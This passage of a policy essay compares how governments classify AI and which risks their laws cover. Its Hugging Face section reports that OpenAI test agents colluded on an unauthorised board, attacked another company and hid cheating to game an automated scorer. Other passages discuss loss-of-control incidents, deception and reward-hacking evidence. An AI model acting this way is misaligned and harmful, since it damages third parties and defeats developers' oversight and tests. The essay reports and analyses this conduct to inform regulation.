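| AI's overall effect on society | 8.21 | 6.64 | 5.32 |

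When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 judgements they measured and was inconclusive on the last. This seriously weakens the claim that words such as "think" and "decide" are enough to make the public fear AI or excuse its developers.

The result for loss of control is weaker than the first column suggests. The combined figure depends heavily on recommendation systems, which few people expect to escape. Policymakers who worry about loss of control are mostly thinking of systems built on language models, and for language models alone the evidence was inconclusive. Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible. When Hou and her co-authors assumed effects half as large, even the Bayes factor for loss of control in recommendation systems fell from 4.88 to 2.58, which is inconclusive.

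The articles about danger had a much clearer effect. Readers' opinion of AI's overall effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 (Bayes factor of 36.87). Both measures rose slightly in the other four groups, so answering the questions twice can't explain the drops. A single reading session can evidently change people's views of AI if the articles contain alarming facts.

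The same articles had no clear effect on views about loss of control, where the Bayes factor of 1.47 was inconclusive, but this may be because of the questions used. Hou and her co-authors used different statements before and after the reading to avoid repetition. One of the earlier statements was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept. One of the later ones was that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the later statements were more extreme. It fell least among those who had read about danger, by 0.14 compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. This suggests that the articles did raise concern about control, but the researchers did not test that comparison.

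There was also moderate evidence that reading about AI's dangers did not change how much responsibility people assigned to developers (3.27) or users (4.83). People can apparently believe that AI is dangerous, and read about a model using blackmail, and still hold the company that developed it responsible for the harm.

These results don't directly contradict Petersen and Almor's. Hou's participants read general articles and then judged new stories whose wording did not depend on their group. Petersen and Almor changed the description of the accident itself. The wording of an incident report may therefore matter more than the general language of a strategy. An official who writes that an agent deleted a hospital's records could easily add which company ran the agent and who gave it permission.

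### Different facts about energy

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested emphasis framing on AI's environmental effects, which often come up when governments treat AI as infrastructure. They surveyed a representative sample of 2,142 people in the United States. Some read that AI could reduce energy use in buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by 40 per cent if combined with other measures. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A control group read neither.

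On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Attributing the information to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. The control group already supported it fairly strongly, at 41.7 on the same scale. The negative text raised support by 5.4 points (p = 0.027). The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), although the paper's abstract reports that positive messages lowered support for regulation. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because the researchers had registered their predictions in advance, but a two-sided test would give a p-value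 of about 0.054 for the negative text, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The positive text had a larger effect on support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling, which rose by 15.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this was because the text and the subsidy both concerned energy use in buildings. The result is roughly what one would expect from Entman's theory, and it also fits the behaviour of governments that describe AI as scarce infrastructure and then pay for more of it.

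Another result fits less well with the theory that stressing one risk pushes others out of people's minds. People who read about AI's electricity use also became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points, although the text mentioned no other danger. Under the theory, one might expect pessimism to stay the same or fall, but concern seems to have spread. The question was very broad, though, and nobody asked these readers about misaligned models or loss of control.

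Openly favourable or hostile descriptions also affect support for AI itself. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample, people who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported AI more than people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including some of menacing film robots, had no effect by themselves but changed the effect of the texts.

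### Emails to American state legislators

Officials may respond differently from the public, because they have advisers, party positions and more practice at spotting persuasion. The closest evidence about them comes from a field experiment by Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University. In late 2021, working with a non-partisan think tank, they emailed all of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes the study as pre-registered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan in advance.

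Each legislator received one of six emails at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who registered for or attended the webinar.

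Stories increased engagement by 30 per cent compared with the control email, and expert information did about as well. In both parties, messages about the economy and international competition attracted no more interest than messages about social and ethical harm. Legislators from states that had not yet passed any AI law were more likely to respond, as were those from legislatures with more staff and resources.

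This is some evidence against the idea that politicians attend to AI only when somebody presents it as an economic opportunity. The evidence is limited because clicking on a link shows only brief interest and doesn't commit a legislator to a vote. Legislators in 2021 had also not yet seen ChatGPT or AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. Both kinds of message concerned familiar political subjects, so an email about a model that evades its developer's monitoring might have drawn many more clicks or many fewer.

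### The experiment nobody has run

None of these researchers varied a legal classification. The nearest attempt is a small pilot survey in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, showed each of 250 people one of five short definitions of AI, all of which described it as a way of finding or connecting patterns in large amounts of data. The two most effective definitions made people more aware of this and less inclined to think of AI as conscious, though one of the two expressly denied that AI has awareness. Overall, 21 per cent of participants said their understanding had changed. A definition can therefore correct some people's picture of AI, at least briefly, but the pilot did not cover which risks a government should regulate.

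A legal definition also differs from a message because it applies whether or not it persuades anyone. The company that sells a hiring tool will have high-risk duties under the AI Act even if its managers find the classification absurd. Hou's null results therefore count against the idea that human-like wording quickly changes what the public thinks, but they don't measure the legal effect of a classification. Brodeur's positive results show that facts about electricity can change an American's answers in an online survey, but they don't show that such facts change what a ministry drafts after months of consultation.

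Most of these experiments also measured opinions within minutes of a single reading. Civil servants may use the same description of AI every day for years, and Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could have effects their study would miss. Even a small effect could matter if it influenced the few people who write a law.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give several hundred civil servants the same account of an AI assistant that schedules surgery at a hospital, changing only whether the first paragraph classifies it as a product, infrastructure or an agent. The officials would list the risks, decide who should have a duty to deal with each one, and divide a budget between computing capacity and safety testing. If those who read "infrastructure" planned carefully for outages but overlooked more often than the others the risk that the assistant would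 cancel difficult operations to meet its target, that would be good evidence that classification affects which risks officials notice. To separate the effect of the word from the effect of the law, the researchers could then give some of the officials a law that attaches different duties to each classification.

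## Comparing the cases: does the classification predict the risks covered?

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best available test is to compare what governments have done. If classification determines which risks a government covers, governments that treat AI as an agent should mostly cover misalignment and loss of control, while those that treat it as a product or as infrastructure mostly should not.

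The table shows the position in early December 2026. A risk is "named" if officials only mention it, and "governed" if somebody has a duty to deal with it and someone checks that they do. "Systemic risk" has its ordinary meaning unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Main classification | Regulated unit | Trigger | Misalignment | Loss of control | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Product | System with an intended purpose | Sale or use for a listed purpose, from December 2027 | Governed in part, once the duties apply | Absent, apart from human oversight | Absent |
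| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Product, with rules based on capabilities | Model | 10^25 training operations, or designation | Governed as a source of loss of control | Governed | Governed in the AI Act's sense |
| Dutch national policy | Infrastructure | Organisations that run important services | Coverage by the Cybersecurity Act | Named | Named | Named; losing access to a model is governed |
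| British policy | Infrastructure, with an agent-like definition | Uses of AI | Varies by sector | Named | Named | Named |
| US federal policy | Infrastructure | None by law | None; voluntary accord | Named | Named | Absent from the accord |
| American product liability | Product | Design of a product | An injury | Governed after an injury | Absent | Absent |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier model, with traits of an agent | Model and developer | 10^26 training operations; revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Governed if it could lead to catastrophe | Governed, weakly | Absent |
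| Chinese rules on generative AI | Public service | Service | Public launch | Governed where it affects content | Absent | Governed for harmful content |
| China's AI Plus and safety frameworks | Infrastructure | None | None | Named | Named | Named |
| Singapore's agent framework | Agent, as a delegate | Companies that deploy agents | None; voluntary | Named in part | Not among its five harms | Named for groups of agents |
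| American advice on control incidents | Agent, with possible aims of its own | Organisations that train or test agents | None; voluntary | Named | Named | Absent |

Each row describes a set of texts rather than a whole country, which makes some governments look less careful than they are. The Dutch strategy never mentions loss of control, but the AI Act also applies in the Netherlands, so developers who sell the most capable models there must address it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* assesses all of a country's laws, strategies and budgets together, because looking only at the best-known document can hide both strengths and gaps. It also warns that a policy may cover AI agents without using the word "agent".

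### Cases that fit the claim and cases that don't

A government's classification of AI predicts fairly well which risks its officials notice. Dutch officials who thought of AI as infrastructure planned in detail for dependence on foreign suppliers and hardly mentioned unpredictable behaviour. China's internet regulator treats chatbots as a public service and mostly tests what they write, not what they do. The British and American governments treat AI mainly as infrastructure, and both name loss of control as a risk but don't govern it.

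Classifying AI as an agent doesn't reliably predict which risks are covered, though this is where the classification ought to predict them best. Singapore's framework, the American advice on control incidents and China's agent policy of May 2026 all describe AI as an agent, but none of them gives developers a firm duty to find out whether their models evade oversight. The American advice describes misaligned behaviour more clearly than most official texts. Thinking of AI as an agent may therefore help officials see the problem, but so far it hasn't led them to make anyone responsible for it.

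The laws that govern loss of control are the EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois have largely followed. They regulate the model instead of its use, and apply once training has used a certain amount of computation. A model has capabilities and tendencies before anyone puts it to a particular use, so a duty attached to the model can begin early enough to help. In these cases, the unit a law regulates, such as the model or its use, is a better predictor of the risks it covers than the general description of AI.

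This pattern deserves little weight because it rests on so few laws, and lawmakers who already worried about dangerous capabilities probably chose to regulate at the level of the model for that reason. Choosing the right unit also makes a duty possible but doesn't guarantee that a government will impose it. Biden's executive order covered models above the same computing threshold that California later adopted, but it only required developers to report.

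Officials who see AI as infrastructure or as a system technology often name systemic risk in the ordinary sense, but they rarely have anyone to hold responsible for it. If wages fall because thousands of firms have adopted AI, no single developer or employer caused the fall. SB 53 excludes such harms because a catastrophe under that law has to come from a single incident.

### Counts of risks across many documents

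*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared policies by counting the types of risk they mention. It sorted the risks in eight government policies and 16 company policies into 45 broad categories. The EU's rules and China's each mentioned 23 of these. The paper gives two different counts for Biden's executive order in the United States, 20 and 16.

The EU and China named the same number of risks, although the EU regulates products and China regulates public services. The content of the lists differed. For example, only China's list included disrupting social order, and only the American list included harm to workers. These differences seem to reflect political priorities at least as much as any view of what AI is.

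When the researchers counted only risks for which the AI Act imposed mandatory requirements, a more useful measure, the EU's total fell from 23 to 7. Most of the other 16 came from non-binding recitals. A similar gap appeared in China. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Baidu repeated more than 90 per cent of the risk categories in the country's generative AI rules in their own policies. One of the two categories they left out was unsafe autonomous operation. Their terms of service made users, rather than the developers, bear the risks.

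These counts are out of date because they predate both the EU's Code of Practice and Trump's revocation of the American order. They also give a passing mention in a recital the same weight as a detailed prohibition, except in that one comparison.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, as well as 35 speeches and public statements. They rated all 14 strategies "high" for how strongly they present AI as a source of economic development. Their safety ratings varied, with Nigeria and Morocco scoring high, six countries scoring low, and the other six strategies falling in between.

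The emphasis on development was the same everywhere, so it can't explain why Morocco takes risk seriously in its strategy and Senegal mostly doesn't. It might explain why nearly all the governments neglected the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology and the possibility of advanced AI with misaligned goals. But every strategy Iluobe and Selvan studied strongly emphasized development, so they couldn't test this. The scores also depend on the choice of document. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored low.

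### The Hugging Face break-in under each classification

One incident shows more precisely what a classification would change. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find security weaknesses. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

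The investigators studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Under their agreement with OpenAI, they did not examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, so their account can't settle whether OpenAI was at fault.

**As a product.** If the agents are a product, OpenAI is the maker and owes its duties mainly to buyers and to the authorities that supervise sales. Hugging Face was neither a buyer nor such an authority, and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems, but according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, this duty binds only providers, the companies that put such systems on the market or into service.

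The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover more. Under Article 55, OpenAI owed the AI Office a report if the Act applied to a model still in testing. The report had to cover "possible corrective measures", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act gave Hugging Face no right to compensation. Greenblatt attributes the smallest share of the activity, roughly 5 per cent, to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the European market, the Act applied most clearly to that model.

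OpenAI has since filed a European report on an earlier episode in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when it received the report. The public therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported the takeover without undue delay, as Article 55 requires.

If regulators treat shared AI platforms as infrastructure, the main duty moves to the victim of the intrusion, Hugging Face. Many developers get models and data from the company, so an authority would ask whether it had secured its network, reported the intrusion quickly and warned its customers. Under the timetable Britain proposed for important services, a company in this position would have 24 hours to notify a regulator. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did, according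 to the Californian broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets.

An infrastructure authority would probably handle this much like any other break-in. It would focus on preventing further intrusions and have little reason to ask why an AI developer's agents had attacked an unrelated party. OpenAI would have obligations only if it counted as a supplier to an essential service, which the British government's recent amendment may allow.

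If the law treats the AI systems as agents and concentrates on what they did, the main duty falls on OpenAI, because it ran them and chose their task, permissions and containment. Under the American advice on control incidents, OpenAI should have warned Hugging Face, but the advice is voluntary, and the agencies published it three months after the attack.

California's SB 53 comes closest to a binding version. But Mission Local reports that at a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The reason may be that loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny. Deception can count without an injury, but Greenblatt found that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, even when they hid their cheating from the scorer. The law's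 confidential summaries of internal risks would not have warned Hugging Face either, because the text of the law on Counsel Stack limits access to officials with a specific need to know.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two laws that don't depend on how AI is classified. One, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The other, public nuisance law, protects rights that a community shares. Bonta's complaint defines AI agents as software that performs tasks with limited human direction, but the alleged wrong is the company's conduct.

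*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes some protections while it experiments. If so, an inspector who examined only the version on sale would learn little about the one that escaped.

California's lawsuit treats OpenAI's duty as one owed to the public. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that people should not have to pay to protect themselves from the company's "unsafe experiments". Florida's earlier lawsuit shows how flexible these older laws are. It treats ChatGPT as both a defective product and a public nuisance, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. Lawyers in the two states chose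 different classifications but made one of the same claims.

The financial penalties may be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If a court counted each incident as one violation by both defendants, the total would be about

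80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could reach a much higher figure by counting violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants a judge to order changes to its practices. Such an order could restrict the company more than anything in SB 53 does.

OpenAI disputes the case. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major developer has found. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided whether the testing was a public nuisance. If Bonta wins, California will have governed this incident mainly through laws that don't mention AI, which would be some evidence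 against the idea that classification determines coverage.

### Rival explanations

Even where a classification and a pattern of coverage go together, something else may have caused both.

Governments may cover the risks their existing institutions know how to handle. Iluobe and Selvan point out that disinformation, bias and breaches of privacy fit familiar rules, have identifiable victims and create political pressure, whereas the concentration of power is diffuse and hard to write laws about. This explains Britain's coverage better than classification does, because no existing British regulator deals with autonomy itself. It explains the EU's AI Office and New York's new office for frontier developers less well, because lawmakers created both to do work that no existing agency was doing.

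**Industrial interests** only partly explain where rules are weakest. If they were the main cause, the weakest rules would be where the leading developers are. The American federal government fits this pattern, but California, home to most of those developers, has a binding law. African governments don't fit either, because they also put adoption first even though the continent produces little AI. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that it accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. They suggest that foreign technology companies help to set the agenda there. Business pressure seems to better explain how bills change in the legislature, as when New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A company's interests can also change, as OpenAI's request to California suggests.

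**Dependence on foreign suppliers** could produce both the infrastructure classification and the missing duties. A small country that buys its AI abroad has good reason to worry about losing access and to avoid antagonizing the companies that provide it. *An Evaluation Framework* adds that a government relying on imported hardware and foreign cloud providers has fewer options for supporting independent tests than one with its own computing capacity. This explanation fits the Netherlands well and Britain fairly well. But the EU also depends on American models and regulates them anyway, presumably because developers don't want to lose such a large market.

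The last possibility is **reverse causation**, in which officials decide what they care about and then choose a description to match. Timing offers a rough test, because names and duties have sometimes changed separately. Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence", but companies' legal duties stayed the same. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and kept studying loss of control. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties but still classified the same systems as high-risk products.

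The order of events elsewhere also suggests that priorities came before classifications. The Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order before its officials had written an AI strategy, and China's internet regulator was supervising online content before it had chatbots to classify. The experiments on wording give little reason to expect that a new label alone would change much.

But a classification can keep having effects after the priorities behind it have changed. The European Commission built its 2021 draft of the AI Act around the sale of products. Five years later, lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. That gap seems to have come from starting with product law, not from anyone thinking escapes were unimportant. Priorities and institutions are probably better than classification at explaining whether a government acts at all, but classification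 helps explain where the gaps are once it has acted.

### Whether the evidence justifies paying little attention

Governments that neglect loss of control may be justified if the evidence for it is weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) judged the quality of 19 studies on eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-replication.

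Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered all of that property, and produced a result that would hold in the real world. A study rated "insufficient" on any of these counted as speculative, regardless of its result. A study whose ratings mostly called for caution could make a property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its result. Only a study with mostly good ratings could support a stronger judgement. An experiment in which a model copies itself between two unprotected computers might therefore provide only weak evidence, even if the model succeeded every time.

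Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible, and none highly plausible. The six include strategic deception and reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its developers reward it. Self-copying was rated speculative because the evidence was contradictory. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider catastrophic misalignment very speculative, could fairly cite this result. Uuk and his co-authors chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, but still found only weak support. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so they had no obvious motive to understate the evidence.

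A rating of "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. For the most dangerous properties, it may be impossible to get good evidence responsibly, because nobody should let a model escape to find out whether it can. The ratings also depend on how strict the raters are. Situational awareness became "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. Uuk and colleagues accept that there is no independent standard for checking their method.

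The review is also dated, because its search for studies ended in August 2025, almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face. At that point, nobody had confirmed that reward hacking emerges under natural conditions. The attack, in which hundreds of agents targeted another company to trick a scorer, comes much closer to confirming this, although the agents were still taking part in a test. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

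The attack is weaker evidence for the review's main concern, an AI system that seeks power and resists correction. Most of the agents were trying to do well in an evaluation. Greenblatt reports that some joined to obtain credentials or infrastructure they could share, which resembles, on a small scale, what we would expect if AI systems gather resources to serve almost any goal. But the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and people regained control.

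Weak evidence would be a poor basis for banning a useful technology, and Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to take resources from risks with stronger evidence. An official with a small budget could reasonably spend more of it on addressing discrimination by hiring tools. But the review supports cheaper measures that would improve the evidence, such as independent assessments, realistic tests and incident reporting.

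Those are largely the duties that Britain and the American federal government have not imposed, and that California has limited to the most serious cases. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents. A government that waits for better evidence before requiring companies to report may wait a long time, because the companies hold much of that evidence.
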